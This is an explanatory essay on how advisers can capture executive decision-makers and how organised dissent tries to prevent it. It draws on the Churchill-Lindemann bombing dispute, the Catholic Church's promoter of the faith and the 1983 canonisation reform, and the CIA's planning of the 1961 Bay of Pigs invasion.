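# Multiple advocacy and devil's advocates in executive decision-making

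## How advisers can capture a decision-maker, and how organised disagreement is meant to prevent it

Decision-makers rely on other people for information and argument, and those people can steer their decisions. Multiple advocacy and devil's advocacy address this old problem of government by organising disagreement among a leader's advisers. A devil's advocate is assigned by the leader to argue against a proposal, regardless of their own view of it. In multiple advocacy, which the American political scientist Alexander George proposed in 1972, advisers who really disagree argue their cases, with balanced resources, before an executive who then decides. The Catholic Church for centuries kept an official to argue against candidates for sainthood, and governments adopted the practice of appointing a devil's advocate in the twentieth century, usually after a disaster.

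In 1942 Winston Churchill had to decide how to use Britain's bombers, and the decision depended on a calculation he could not check. Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), a physicist and Churchill's closest scientific adviser, estimated that if Britain put all its effort into making and using bombers, it could destroy half the houses in Germany's larger towns within eighteen months. Henry Tizard, a chemist who had driven the development of radar, went through the statistics and concluded that the estimate was five times too high. Jardine's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* retells the quarrel from lectures that C. P. Snow, a novelist and former civil servant, gave at Harvard in 1960. In Snow's version, everyone agreed that the offensive was not worth concentrating on if Tizard's figure was right, but Lindemann won because Churchill trusted him.

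The letters of the time complicate this a little. In Sir Archibald Sinclair's minute to Winston Churchill (6 April 1942), the air minister called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", with some conditions about bomber production. Henry Tizard's minute to Lord Cherwell, as Lindemann then was (20 April 1942), doubted that the policy could be decisive before the middle of 1943. Lord Cherwell's letter to Henry Tizard (22 April 1942) replied that even a campaign on Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany, so Lindemann did not think the lower number ruled out the plan. Snow also said that the postwar survey found a tenfold error, and later cited the British official history in support. Solly Zuckerman's letter to the Earl of Birkenhead (20 May 1961) traces the tenfold figure to a memorial address by the physicist Patrick Blackett. Zuckerman had found nothing about an overestimate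 in the American survey's report on housing.

Snow called Lindemann's position "court politics", which The Washington Times (2013), reviewing a reissue of the lectures, quotes as exerting power through someone who holds a concentration of it. By Snow's account, Tizard was the most senior scientific adviser on the government's payroll in 1940, and Lindemann held no official post. Yet Tizard learned from a single conversation that year that his authority was over, and he resigned within three weeks. Langworth, in *Frederick Lindemann*, objects that Churchill had plenty of other scientists to hand, and that Lindemann had brought several of the critics to Churchill's attention. That is a fair objection to the idea that Lindemann was Churchill's only scientific influence. It also makes the case more useful, because it means that having able critics in the government did not settle whose calculations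 the prime minister would use.

### The routes to capture

Capture happens when a decision-maker keeps formal authority, as Churchill did, but their judgement comes to serve an adviser's aims or assumptions. It does not require bad faith. Lindemann seems to have believed the figures, and an adviser who is sincerely mistaken can capture a leader as firmly as an ambitious one.

The most direct way for an adviser to capture a decision-maker is to control information. Often the adviser can do this just by choosing whom to ask, without hiding anything. Renshon and Renshon (2008), in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, give an example from the Vietnam War, when officials who thought the war was going badly pressed for an "impartial" estimate from the intelligence agencies, knowing what answer those agencies would give. The officials may well have been right about the war,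 but they were still choosing evidence to fit their case.

Advisers can also settle their differences before the executive hears of them. Officials who want to protect their standing and avoid uncertainty have reason to bargain among themselves first, and the executive then meets a group already committed to one course. The executive may still appear to have a choice. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, collects complaints about "straw man" options, which officials add to a paper to make the favoured option look better. Sometimes the bargain is to avoid raising an issue at all. George cites an account by the political scientist I. M. Destler of the policy on biological weapons. According to Destler, only the United States Army really wanted to keep the weapons, and mainly the branch that specialised in them. The question did not reach the president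 because neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. Destler gave a new system of formal policy studies much of the credit for President Nixon's eventual decision to renounce the weapons.

The official who runs the process draws up the agenda, summarises the papers and decides who attends. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, describes the "neutral broker", a staff member who reports every adviser's view faithfully and may still give a personal opinion, so long as it does not unfairly undercut the others. The job makes advocacy tempting, because the person who summarises the options usually knows enough to prefer one. If the broker becomes an advocate, the president has to find out alone whether anyone's case has been left out. Once the other advisers suspect that their views are not reaching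 the president, they open private channels, and the orderly process becomes a contest for access.

Hearing regular objections does not protect a leader if the objections have become a ritual that no longer affects the decision. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), an account by a former White House and State Department specialist on East Asia, describes how officials domesticated dissent in this way. They encouraged George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, to act as the house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and periodically invited him to say his piece. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good about having fought and the others about having listened.

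Influence can also run the other way, from the leader to the advisers. Advisers who know what the leader wants to hear tend to say it, and the leader then hears their own opinion back as if it were independent advice. Pfiffner quotes a memorandum by John McCone, the director of the CIA, recording that President Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". Strictly speaking, nobody has captured such a leader, who is still acting on their own assumptions, but the advisers no longer check those assumptions. This also makes capture easier, because an adviser who knows the leader's wishes can frame a proposal to match them and meet little resistance.

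### Four ways to organise disagreement

Suppose the mayor of a river town must decide whether to spend the town's savings on a flood wall. The chief engineer recommends the wall, relying on a computer model that the mayor cannot understand.

The mayor might use devil's advocacy and order the deputy treasurer to attack the plan. The deputy, who may like the wall, reads the engineer's report and notices that the budget leaves out upkeep and that the model allows for no flood higher than those of the past fifty years. Devil's advocacy takes little effort and is always available, but it produces criticism of one plan without offering a rival, and everyone in the room knows that the critic is playing a part. George and Stern (2002) reviewed three decades of research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* and judged that the method gives some help against conformity but is difficult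 to put into practice. Part of the difficulty, as Renshon and Renshon explain, is that an assigned critic is unlikely to gather allies and try to block the majority.

Psychologists call dissent authentic when the dissenter sincerely holds the view rather than having been assigned it. Suppose a town's hydrologist believes that a proposed flood wall will push water onto the district downstream. The hydrologist has measurements to support this view, talks to the councillors from that district, and raises the objection again after losing the first vote. The mayor cannot count on this kind of dissent, because nobody can be ordered to hold a belief, and a hydrologist who fears for the job may keep quiet.

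In dialectical inquiry, the mayor sets up a second team and asks for a complete counter-plan. The team first lists the wall plan's assumptions, such as that the danger comes from the river and that people will keep living on the low ground. It then reverses them and works out what would follow. If the danger is heavy rain overwhelming the drains, the money should go on bigger drains and storage ponds, and perhaps on moving some houses. Both teams then argue from the same data before the mayor, who sees which assumptions the choice depends on. Richard Mason's 1968 doctoral dissertation on "counterplanning" in business is an early treatment of the method. Dialectical inquiry takes far more work than using a devil's advocate, and reversing a wrong assumption may produce another wrong one.

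Multiple advocacy starts from the disagreements the town already has. The engineer wants the wall, the hydrologist wants ponds, and the treasurer wants to keep the savings and buy insurance. The mayor gives each of them staff time, access to the model and a proper hearing. A neutral official, whom George calls the custodian, keeps the debate balanced. If the town clerk is the custodian and nobody is speaking for the district downstream, the clerk finds someone who will. If the treasurer cannot read the model, the clerk hires a consultant who can. The mayor then decides, and does not have to choose a compromise.

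These arrangements protect against different things. A deputy treasurer who works only from the engineer's report still depends on the engineer's information, while a hydrologist with independent measurements does not. A counter-plan makes it harder to present a deliberately weak alternative, since a separate team has to develop the alternative properly. None of them helps much if the mayor has already promised the wall in public. As soon as George's article appeared, Destler (1972) objected in *Comment* that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to how its holder would get the leverage to perform it. A town clerk can ask the chief engineer to hand over the model, but whether the engineer complies depends on whether the mayor backs the clerk.

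### When there is too much conflict

Too much argument can also harm decision-making. Renshon and Renshon, drawing on George's work, relate that President Taft was almost paralysed by the conflicting advice of the people around him. George and Stern identify two dangers, excessive conformity and destructive conflict. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for the first, in which a close group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of alternatives. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, Mintz and Wayne use "polythink", a term Mintz had already used with other colleagues in 2005, for the opposite extreme, in which a group is so divided that it can hardly form a policy.

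Mintz and Wayne describe several ways that division among advisers can do damage. Advisers who are losing an argument leak to the press or give the leader selected facts. Members compromise on whatever most of them can tolerate. In 2009, for example, the Obama administration considered a promise to withdraw troops from Iraq in sixteen months and a military plan for twenty-three, and it settled on nineteen. A group may keep an old policy because it cannot agree on a new one, as Mintz and Wayne argue the administration did that year when it fell back on containing Iran. They also point out that a badly divided group may consider fewer options, because the leader rejects some early to keep the debate manageable.

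In the Iraq example, nineteen months suggests a bargain because it is halfway between two other figures, but it might also have been about right, and the arithmetic alone does not establish which explanation is correct. Even without this example, disagreement takes time and erodes trust, and the leader bears some of that burden personally. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, observed in a passage Destler quotes that a president who chooses between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. The adviser whose advice is rejected may then have to carry out the decision.

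### Judging the process and judging the outcome

Renshon and Renshon reject judging these arrangements by their results. They write that a good outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision, since subordinates can carry out orders badly, opponents react, and luck also affects the outcome. George likewise distinguishes "decisional output", the decision itself, from "policy outcome", what happened afterwards.

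If the mayor builds the wall after hearing only the engineer, and the river then stays low for twenty years, the dry streets are no evidence that the mayor chose well. Even where outcomes are evidence of how well a decision was made, a single case provides very little, and each crisis happens only once. Suppose careful processes lead to good results 70 per cent of the time and careless ones 50 per cent. Someone who thinks a government was equally likely to have used either, and then learns that things went well, should raise the probability that the process was careful only to 58 per cent (0.7 divided by 1.2).

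Snow objected that a prime minister who could not follow the bombing calculation let one trusted scientist have the last word on it. This objection to how the decision was made can be judged without settling the long dispute over what the bombing achieved. Blackett called the offensive "an expensive failure", and Jardine, who sides with Snow, accepts that the debate continues.

Judging a decision by its process also has limits. George himself came to think that a sound decision does not always require a thorough review of the options, and that a leader may reasonably steer discussion away from options already discarded for good reasons. A government can follow every step of a good process, including papers and hearings, when it has already made the decision. Anyone judging a process therefore has to look beyond its form and ask who chose the dissenters, what information they could see, what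 they risked by dissenting, and whether the decision changed.

The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 shows why the choice of dissenters matters. The Pentagon traditionally used a "murder board", a panel of experienced officers who tried to find enough flaws in a plan to have it rejected. To keep the rescue plan secret, nobody convened one, so the planners reviewed their own work. President Carter gave the final approval at a meeting held just after Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State and the mission's only sceptic, had left town.

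Dissenters can test a claim only if they can see the evidence behind it. Tizard could work through Lindemann's statistics, so he could estimate the size of the error. A critic who sees only the finished recommendation can say little more than that it might be wrong.

Officials often hold back even when no one threatens them. Thomson describes an "effectiveness trap" in which they keep quiet on one issue so that they will still have influence on the next, and stay in their posts for the same reason. An assigned critic may risk less by objecting, but the objections are easier to discount because the critic was told to make them.

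Whether dissent changed the decision is the hardest thing to establish. A leader who hears a strong objection and keeps to the plan may have weighed it and found it unconvincing, and dissent may change the timing or the safeguards without changing the main decision. Thomson would not say that even Ball's dissent had no effect. The escalation continued, but it might have gone faster had Ball kept silent.

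## The Catholic Church's promoter of the faith

From 1631 to 1983, a Catholic Church official called the promoter of the faith had a standing duty to object to proposed saints. He was nicknamed the "devil's advocate", though the Church never made that name official. He served the pope, who alone can decide to canonise someone, that is, to declare a dead person a saint whom Catholics everywhere may venerate.

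A pope deciding on a candidate for sainthood hears mostly from people who want him to say yes. The case for a candidate, which the Church calls a cause, can start only if many people already believe that the person was holy. Its supporters know the witnesses and choose what to present. They are usually sincere, but devotion can lead people to overlook a great deal. In 1171 Pope Alexander III wrote to the king of Sweden about a man whom some of the king's subjects honoured as a martyr. *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification* (Gray, 2015) recounts that the man was running a monastery while its abbot was away, got drunk, and tried to stab two monks after dinner, and that they clubbed him to death.

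### From criminal procedure to a permanent office

The office grew out of a difficulty in criminal law. Church courts had inherited from Rome the principle that a judgment needs an accuser, an accused and a judge, and that nobody may be both accuser and judge. But few people dared to accuse, because an accuser who failed to prove the charge could suffer the penalty that the accused would have faced. Around 1200 Pope Innocent III therefore let judges open an inquiry themselves when an offence was common talk, arguing that the public outcry was the accuser. The judge still had to write out the accusation, however, and people doubted that he could then weigh it fairly. By the late thirteenth century courts in France had begun to use a separate official, the *promotor fiscalis*, to bring the charge so that the judge only had to decide it.

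Canon lawyers used much the same procedure to investigate candidates for sainthood. It centred on the contradictorium, in which two opposed parties argue before an impartial judge. A postulator, who represented the supporters, brought the petition. Because the candidate was dead, someone else had to argue against it, but nobody held that job in the thirteenth century. After Gregory IX formally reserved canonisation to the pope in 1234, cardinals and other senior churchmen debated both sides among themselves. Gray considers this a real contradictorium without the later formalities, but sees a weakness in it, because people who must supply both sides of an argument tend to form an opinion early and then discount whatever does not fit.

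The role of a separate opponent developed gradually. In 1436, when the Council of Basel was discussing Peter of Luxemburg, a bishop asked to hear from the "procurator of the faith" before the council concluded. Pope Leo X used the title "promoter of the faith" in a letter of 1519. Over the next century, the *promotor fiscalis* often did the work, one cause at a time. By 1567, the judges of the Roman Rota, a papal court, were complaining about this because the same man was also responsible for punishing criminals.

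Pope Sixtus V founded the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled causes, in a bull dated 22 January 1588. The bull did not mention a promoter, although popular accounts usually say that Sixtus created the office in 1587. They probably give that year because the year used to date papal bulls then began on 25 March, so January 1588 still counted as 1587. The Congregation began to summon the *promotor fiscalis* regularly in the early 1590s, and a document of 1595 describes him as the adversary of the parties. In January 1630 Urban VIII ordered the promoter to put his difficulties in writing, and a year later he appointed Antonio Cerri as the first permanent promoter of the faith.

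Under his letter of appointment, Cerri could speak at any meeting about any cause, including meetings before the pope. He could also write the questions for witnesses, read the candidate's papers, visit the grave, demand authentic copies of the evidence, and send deputies to act for him anywhere in the world. These powers were close to a prosecutor's, and they let him find out what was missing from the supporters' account instead of relying on it.

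In 1708 Clement XI began to separate the promoter's work from criminal prosecution, and gave a share of it to a lawyer named Prospero Lambertini. Lambertini was the chief promoter from 1712 to 1728, wrote the standard treatise on canonisation, and in 1740 became Pope Benedict XIV. The next year he applied the same idea to marriage. Church judges were annulling marriages too easily, and in Poland some people had married three or four times in church while their earlier spouses were still alive. When a husband and wife both want an annulment, neither has a reason to argue against it. Benedict therefore required every annulment case to include a "defender of the bond", who had to argue that the marriage was valid.

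### A cause under the 1917 code

The 1917 Code of Canon Law kept most of this practice and organized it. A cause went through two rounds of evidence, one under the local bishop and one under the pope, with written argument after each.

A cause for sainthood began when a postulator petitioned the bishop. If the bishop agreed, he named judges, a notary and a local promoter of the faith, and published an edict calling for everything the candidate had written. Catholics who knew anything against the candidate had to report it, even if nobody had asked them. Their letters went to the promoter, and the inquiry could not close until he had gone through them.

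The postulator supplied a list of witnesses and a set of topics. The promoter turned the topics into questions, which had to be neutral, historical and not leading. He also called his own witnesses, especially people who might have something substantial to say against the candidate. The judge put the questions, and the promoter could request others during the testimony. The postulator had to stay out of the room so that he could not prepare the next witness. Officials swore, on pain of excommunication, to keep the proceedings secret and accept no gifts. A session was invalid if the promoter was absent and had not been summoned.

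This first round had to establish that the candidate had a real and spontaneous reputation for holiness, and that nobody had started venerating them too soon. It did not have to prove that the candidate had been holy. The file then went to Rome, where an advocate for the supporters wrote a brief and a summary of the evidence. A deputy of the Promoter General, as the promoter in Rome was called, checked the summary against the transcript. The Promoter General wrote his objections, known as animadversions, and the advocate replied in writing. The cardinals of the Congregation considered both and advised the pope, who decided whether to take up the cause.

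If he did, a second round examined the candidate's life or martyrdom in detail. For candidates who were not martyrs, it considered whether they had practised virtues such as faith, justice and courage to a heroic degree. The Promoter General appointed two deputies to attend, and no session was valid without at least one of them. He also wrote new questions and sent them under seal. He based them on the objections he and the advocate had already argued over, so that witnesses in the candidate's home town could be asked about doubts raised in Rome.

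The Congregation then considered the merits in three meetings. The cardinal in charge of the cause attended the first with the consultors, the Congregation's expert advisers. The other cardinals joined for the second, and the third took place before the pope. The Promoter General could raise new objections before each meeting, and the advocate could answer them, so an answer that had not satisfied the consultors could come up again in front of the cardinals. Miracles had their own examination, normally with two experts who did not know of each other. The standard throughout was moral certainty, which excludes reasonable doubt but not every possibility of error. The pope made the final decision and could refuse even a well-proved candidate, because nobody had a right to become a saint.

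The promoter did not have to invent objections. In 1610 Giovanni Battista Spada, acting as promoter in the cause of Charles Borromeo, a former archbishop of Milan, declared that he had nothing to say against the arguments for canonisation. The canonist J. Noval, in a commentary on the 1917 code, wrote that a promoter should not resist with all his strength and look only at the unfavourable evidence. In Gray's English version, Noval finds some fault with a promoter who openly admits well-proved facts, but the Latin that Gray prints below it means the opposite, that such a promoter fulfils his office very well. Noval did want promoters to raise even slight difficulties on the main questions, because a difficulty that looks slight often turns out to be serious. Letting the critic concede is practical, because if he objects equally strongly to everyone, his objections do not help the judges tell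 a doubtful candidate from a good one.

### The dispute before the 1983 reform

Historians were gaining influence in the Congregation well before 1983. Cross-examination was little use for candidates who had died centuries earlier, and the 1917 code gave documents only limited weight as proof. Pius XI set up a historical section, and in 1930 the Church dropped the second round of evidence for old causes. In 1969 Paul VI merged the two rounds for recent causes.

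The 1969 change weakened the promoter's role more than it may seem. The Promoter General still wrote the questions for witnesses, but he had to write them before the formal inquiry began, from whatever the bishop had sent with the request to open the cause. His objections to the first round of evidence could no longer shape a second one. The Congregation could ask the bishop for more evidence to fix problems, but this was no longer a regular stage. The Promoter General also stopped appointing deputies to attend the local hearings, and Gray thinks that the bishops' promoters felt less accountable to him as a result.

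Fabijan Veraja, an official of the Congregation, thought that these reforms had not gone far enough. He complained that people were still thinking in the categories of the old code even though circumstances had changed. He also held that documents could sometimes prove more than witnesses' statements. On this view, the important criticism happens while a scholar finds and dates the documents and works out what their writers were in a position to know. A formal exchange of objections and replies afterwards would serve no practical purpose.

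In 1979, Michele D'Alfonso defended the older method because he considered an argument between two opposed parties the best way for a tribunal to reach moral certainty. Two years later, the American canonist Edward Egan made a similar case about church trials in general. He reasoned that if one person has done everything possible to prove a claim and another everything possible to disprove it, in the open and under fixed rules, those deciding have good reason to trust the result.

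Veraja had a strong point about old causes, where the promoter could not use his best tool, questioning witnesses. But a historian may spend years on one candidate, working from papers kept by the candidate's admirers, and may come to want the cause to succeed. Careful dating of letters will not correct that bias, but a second person with a duty to object might. A promoter can also use historical criticism to write his objections, and Gray, who values the newer methods, argues that the contradictorium is still useful alongside them.

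### What changed in 1983

John Paul II issued the new law in January 1983. It created a College of Relators, whose members each take charge of a cause in Rome and supervise the writing of the position paper on the candidate. In the dioceses, a "promoter of justice" replaced the local promoter of the faith. Gray notes that the law no longer explicitly requires either the promoter of justice or the promoter in Rome to oppose a cause, and concludes that the reform substantially weakened the contradictorium.

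The office of promoter of the faith still exists, with the second title of "prelate theologian", although people often say the Church abolished it. But under the 1983 constitution, *Divinus perfectionis Magister*, the promoter presides over the meeting of theological consultors and votes in it. Gray suggests testing any version of the procedure by asking who argues for the candidate, who argues against and who judges. The promoter used to argue against the candidate, but is now at least partly a judge because he chairs the meeting and votes.

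Alberto Royo Mejía, who holds the office, describes more continuity than Gray does. Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024) describes the promoter's role as preparing in writing every possible argument against the candidate. Royo compares the role to a prosecutor's and says that the popular name has gone but "the idea is the same". This may be true of how he works without contradicting Gray, who is writing about what the law demands. The difference would matter if a promoter preferred not to object. He would have been neglecting his duty under the old code, but that is harder to say now.

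Royo told Martínez-Bordiú, a Rome correspondent, that causes used to get stuck in "a very tight funnel" because the promoter alone had to study them all. Relators now look for the problems first, and by the time a cause reaches the promoter it is "very refined and very prepared". This is quicker, and it catches gaps while there is still time to search an archive. But the promoter now sees the case after someone else has worked on its weak points. This helps him if the relator has resolved the difficulties and harms him if the relator has only learned how to present them, and a promoter who starts from the finished paper may find it hard to tell which has happened.

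### Whether the reform multiplied the saints

A popular claim holds that the Church got rid of its devil's advocate and then began naming many more saints. The numbers did rise steeply. *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009* (Barro and McCleary, 2011) counts beatifications and canonisations under 38 popes, leaving out martyrs, whom popes often beatify in large groups. Beatification is the stage before canonisation and gives the candidate the title "blessed". Popes before John Paul II beatified between 0 and 2 people a year. John Paul II beatified 12 a year, and Benedict XVI 11 a year up to 2009. These two popes account for 371 of the 630 beatifications counted.

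But John Paul II became pope in 1978, more than four years before the reform. In their statistical analysis, Barro and McCleary find him and Benedict exceptional compared with earlier popes, but they do not separate the effect of the new law from the effect of the popes themselves. Their totals allow a rough check. They count 345 beatifications from 1983 to 2009 and 371 by the two popes overall, so John Paul II must have made the other 26 before 1983.

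| Period | Beatifications, without martyrs | Per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1590 to John Paul II's election in 1978 | 259 | 0.7 |
| John Paul II, before 1983 | 26 | 6 |
| John Paul II, from 1983 | 293 | 13 |
| Benedict XVI, to the end of 2009 | 52 | 11 |

The pace was therefore already about three times the earlier maximum under the old law, and it roughly doubled afterwards. The 1983 reform cannot have caused the first increase. It might have caused the second, but it also reduced the number of miracles required, from at least two to one for beatification and from two more to one more for canonisation. If the relators cleared a backlog, as Royo says, that would also have raised the numbers without any change in how hard anyone objected. Causes also take years, so many of the people beatified in the mid-1980s must have gone through most of their examination under the old rules.

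Paul VI weakened the promoter's control over the evidence in 1969 and was pope for another nine years, yet the rate stayed below two a year. Nine years may be too short for a change in procedure to show up in the rate, but the result fits the view that the number of saints depends largely on how many a pope wants. Barro and McCleary suspect that standards for beatification fell under the last two popes in their data. They also find signs that, since about 1900, the Church has named saints partly in response to competition from Protestant and Evangelical churches.

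Canonisations rose too, to 3 a year under John Paul II and 6 under Benedict XVI. Part of Benedict's figure comes from the many people John Paul II had beatified who were awaiting canonisation. Pope Francis, who reigned from 2013 to 2025, canonised more than 900 people, but about 800 of them were inhabitants of Otranto in southern Italy whom Ottoman soldiers killed in 1480. Because they were martyrs, Francis's total cannot be added directly to Barro and McCleary's series.

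None of these figures measures mistakes. A higher rate could mean that the Church now approves people it would once have turned down, or that it now reaches good candidates who would once have waited a century. The number of causes stopped by a promoter's objections, before and after 1983, would be much better evidence about the office.

### What protected the promoter's independence

The old promoter's main protection was that the church required one. A hearing was invalid if the bishop left out the promoter, whereas the planners of the 1980 hostage rescue could skip their usual panel of critics. The office also had its own deputies and independent access to the evidence. It passed from one holder to the next, as did the standing office for dissent that Israel's military intelligence set up after 1973.

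The written record also protected the promoter. The consultors, the cardinals and the pope received his objections in the same file as the advocate's replies, so no intermediary could soften them in a summary. Because the advocate had to answer the objections, nobody could simply discount them, as people may do with the assigned critics in psychologists' experiments, or hear them and move on, as George Ball's colleagues could do with his objections to the Vietnam War.

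The promoter's objections did not make him seem disloyal, because everyone understood that objecting was his job. He could raise a doubt about a popular candidate without believing that the candidate was a fraud. Lambertini spent sixteen years as chief promoter and was later elected pope. One career does not prove much, but a similar example would be hard to find among presidential advisers who habitually disagreed.

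The arrangement was weaker in the dioceses, because the bishop who had agreed to open the cause also chose the promoter who was supposed to find fault with it. At the end of the local inquiry, the promoter wrote to the Promoter General about the witnesses' reliability and whether everyone had followed the rules. According to Gray, these letters often followed a standard formula, saying that everyone had taken the greatest care and that the witnesses seemed trustworthy. The promoter was free to add his own doubts about the candidate but usually did not. Such letters gave Rome very little information, and they suggest that part of the procedure had become a ritual even while the law was at its strictest.

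In Rome the promoter had no protection against the pope, who appointed him, judged the cause and made the law. Popes sometimes set aside their own rules. Before 1983 a candidate was supposed to have been dead for fifty years, but 37 of the 285 people whom Barro and McCleary count as beatified up to 1982 had been dead for less time. The promoter could make sure that a pope heard the case against a candidate, but he had no veto if the pope was not persuaded. He also could not stop a pope from rewriting his duties, as John Paul II did in 1983.

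## The Bay of Pigs, 1961

On 17 April 1961 a brigade of about 1,500 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had recruited, armed and trained them, and it ran the operation. Castro's forces defeated them in under three days. John F. Kennedy, who had been president for less than three months, had heard objections to the plan from his secretary of state, a White House aide and a senior senator, but let it go ahead.

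### How the plan changed

In March 1960, President Eisenhower approved a CIA plan to train small groups of exiles, slip them into Cuba and build up a guerrilla resistance over many months. *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961* describes how this plan became an invasion. Supply drops failed, Castro's police arrested agents, and in November 1960 the CIA began retraining the exiles as a conventional landing force. The cost rose from an estimated $4.4 million to more than $46 million.

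Richard Bissell, the CIA's deputy director for plans, was the main force behind the invasion. In a paper given to Kennedy on 17 February 1961, the agency argued that small guerrilla landings would not work and that time was running out. It predicted that the exile brigade had a good chance of overthrowing Castro, or would at least start a damaging civil war. The planners wanted to land near Trinidad, a port close to the Escambray mountains, where the exiles could join other guerrillas if the landing failed.

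Kennedy wanted Castro gone but did not want the United States to be seen removing him. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* lists the changes he asked for in the invasion plan. On 11 March he rejected a landing at Trinidad as too conspicuous. Four days later the CIA offered the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles to the west, with an airstrip that the exiles' bombers could appear to be using. Kennedy then asked for the ships to be gone by dawn. Lemnitzer ordered the escorting American destroyers to stay 20 miles from the target area so that Washington could deny involvement (*Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Lemnitzer)*, 1961). On the evening of 16 April, with the brigade at sea, Kennedy called off the next morning's air strikes, which were meant to destroy the rest of Castro's air force.

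Most of these changes made the landing easier to deny but less likely to succeed. The swamp cut the brigade off from the mountains. When Kennedy asked on 29 March whether the men could still scatter and fight as guerrillas, Bissell replied that failure would mean withdrawing the whole force. Yet General Maxwell Taylor's inquiry later concluded that belief in the guerrilla option had greatly influenced the president and his senior officials.

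Kennedy had approved the revised plan on 16 March but kept the right to cancel it. The deadline for turning the ships back was noon on 16 April. According to Kirkpatrick, Bissell checked with national security adviser McGeorge Bundy shortly after noon, found that Kennedy had not ordered a halt, and told the landing force to proceed.

### The planners as judges of their own plan

The invasion could succeed only if many Cubans joined it. In a Harvard teaching case, Bates and Rosenbloom report that CIA analysts repeatedly described massive popular support for Castro, but that Allen Dulles, the agency's director, disagreed with them. Kirkpatrick found that the latest intelligence studies in early 1961 also contained clear warnings that the project needed a calm reappraisal.

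But the project had its own intelligence unit. Its chief had placed four officers inside the paramilitary section, under Colonel Jack Hawkins, the marine preparing the landing force. They interpreted reports from across the government for the invasion plans. The head of the section that collected intelligence from Cuba did not attend the project's staff meetings and could not enter its war room. Kirkpatrick thought that officers so involved in the preparations could not judge the evidence objectively. The CIA had failed to build a guerrilla movement, so the plan relied instead on these officers' conclusion that a landing would set off an uprising.

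On 11 March the planners estimated that Cuba had 1,200 guerrillas and another 1,000 people engaged in conspiracy and sabotage. By 12 April they reported nearly 7,000 "insurgents", although the CIA had suspended its flights over Cuba two weeks earlier. Kirkpatrick took the word to cover potential rebels, or just civilians who opposed Castro. He found no evidence of an organised resistance under anyone's control.

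Other people in the CIA could have checked the plan, but few did. The agency's project review committee never examined it, and the planners did not fully consult the senior technical staffs. The chief of operations twice heard warnings of dangerous mismanagement but chose not to get involved. The planners tried to get an internal review by briefing two generals and an admiral, but one of the generals, Dulles's deputy Charles Cabell, was helping to run the air operations.

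The main outside check was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who were sceptical at first. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting of 28 January records that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, wanted the CIA told that its plan was not a good one, and that General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chiefs' chairman, agreed. Eleven days later, Bundy told Kennedy in a memo, quoted in an A-Mark Foundation chronology, that Defense and the CIA were "quite enthusiastic".

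Between those dates the Joint Chiefs of Staff had evaluated the Trinidad plan and given it "a fair chance of ultimate success", but no numerical odds. They said the Cuban army could eventually overcome the beachhead unless there was a large uprising or substantial reinforcement, and acknowledged that they were judging the brigade from second- and third-hand reports. They relied on a CIA estimate of Cuba's air defences and warned that the air strikes could fail if Cuba turned out to have jets and pilots. Their own list of Cuban aircraft contained no jets. In April, Castro's T-33 jet trainers shot down several of the exiles' bombers.

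The Joint Chiefs asked to send their own officers to inspect the brigade. Three went to Guatemala and reported favorably on its training and morale, but one of them found the supply arrangements inadequate. The inspection was a useful independent check on the brigade, though it could not establish whether Cubans would rise in support.

When the landing site changed from Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs, the chiefs called the new plan feasible but still preferred Trinidad. They later told an inquiry that they had heard the final version only orally, regarded the operation as the CIA's, and relied on the agency's assurance that many insurgents would join. CIA officials, in turn, defended the plan by citing the chiefs' approval. In *Explaining the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, 1965 Decisions*, a study for the US Army War College, Keough (1984) judged that the chiefs had almost no influence.

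On 13 April Hawkins, the officer who had prepared the brigade, reported by telegram that he was even more confident in it, including in its ability to overthrow Castro. The State Department's historians write that this largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts.

Three days later, when Kennedy cancelled the air strikes, Hawkins and the project's chief urged Bissell to insist that the decision would be disastrous. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, offered to let Bissell and Cabell telephone the president. They declined, and Rusk concluded that the strikes were not vital. Kirkpatrick thought Castro's forces might have crushed 1,500 men even if the strikes had gone ahead, so he did not accept the popular view that the cancellation was the chief cause of the defeat.

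Pfeiffer, a CIA historian, strongly disputed Kirkpatrick's conclusions in a draft that the agency left unpublished. Kirkpatrick also judged only CIA employees, so he could hardly have found Kennedy at fault. His account of who reviewed the plan and who interpreted the intelligence is more useful here than his verdict on who was to blame for the defeat.

### What happened to the doubts

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected early. In February he warned, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised the action. He then suggested ways to limit the damage, including a covert operation to lure Castro into attacking Haiti first. That month Mann told Rusk, in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs (Mann)*, that if the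 United States had to use force, it should do so openly.

On 4 April Kennedy invited J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, to a meeting about the plan. According to General Gray's notes, Fulbright spoke against it and Rusk also opposed it. McNamara approved of the general idea. So did Mann, although the plan now depended on concealment. The State Department's later summary of the meeting presents Fulbright as the only opponent. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the next meeting, Rusk told Kennedy that the plan was as good as anyone could devise.

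Kennedy did look for an alternative. The A-Mark Foundation chronology records that he said in February he would prefer to infiltrate the exiles. On 4 April he again proposed landing them in groups of 200 to 250. Hawkins answered that small groups would alert Castro, who would eliminate them one by one. Hawkins may well have been right, given what had happened to earlier agents, but he was judging the main alternative to an invasion he had helped plan.

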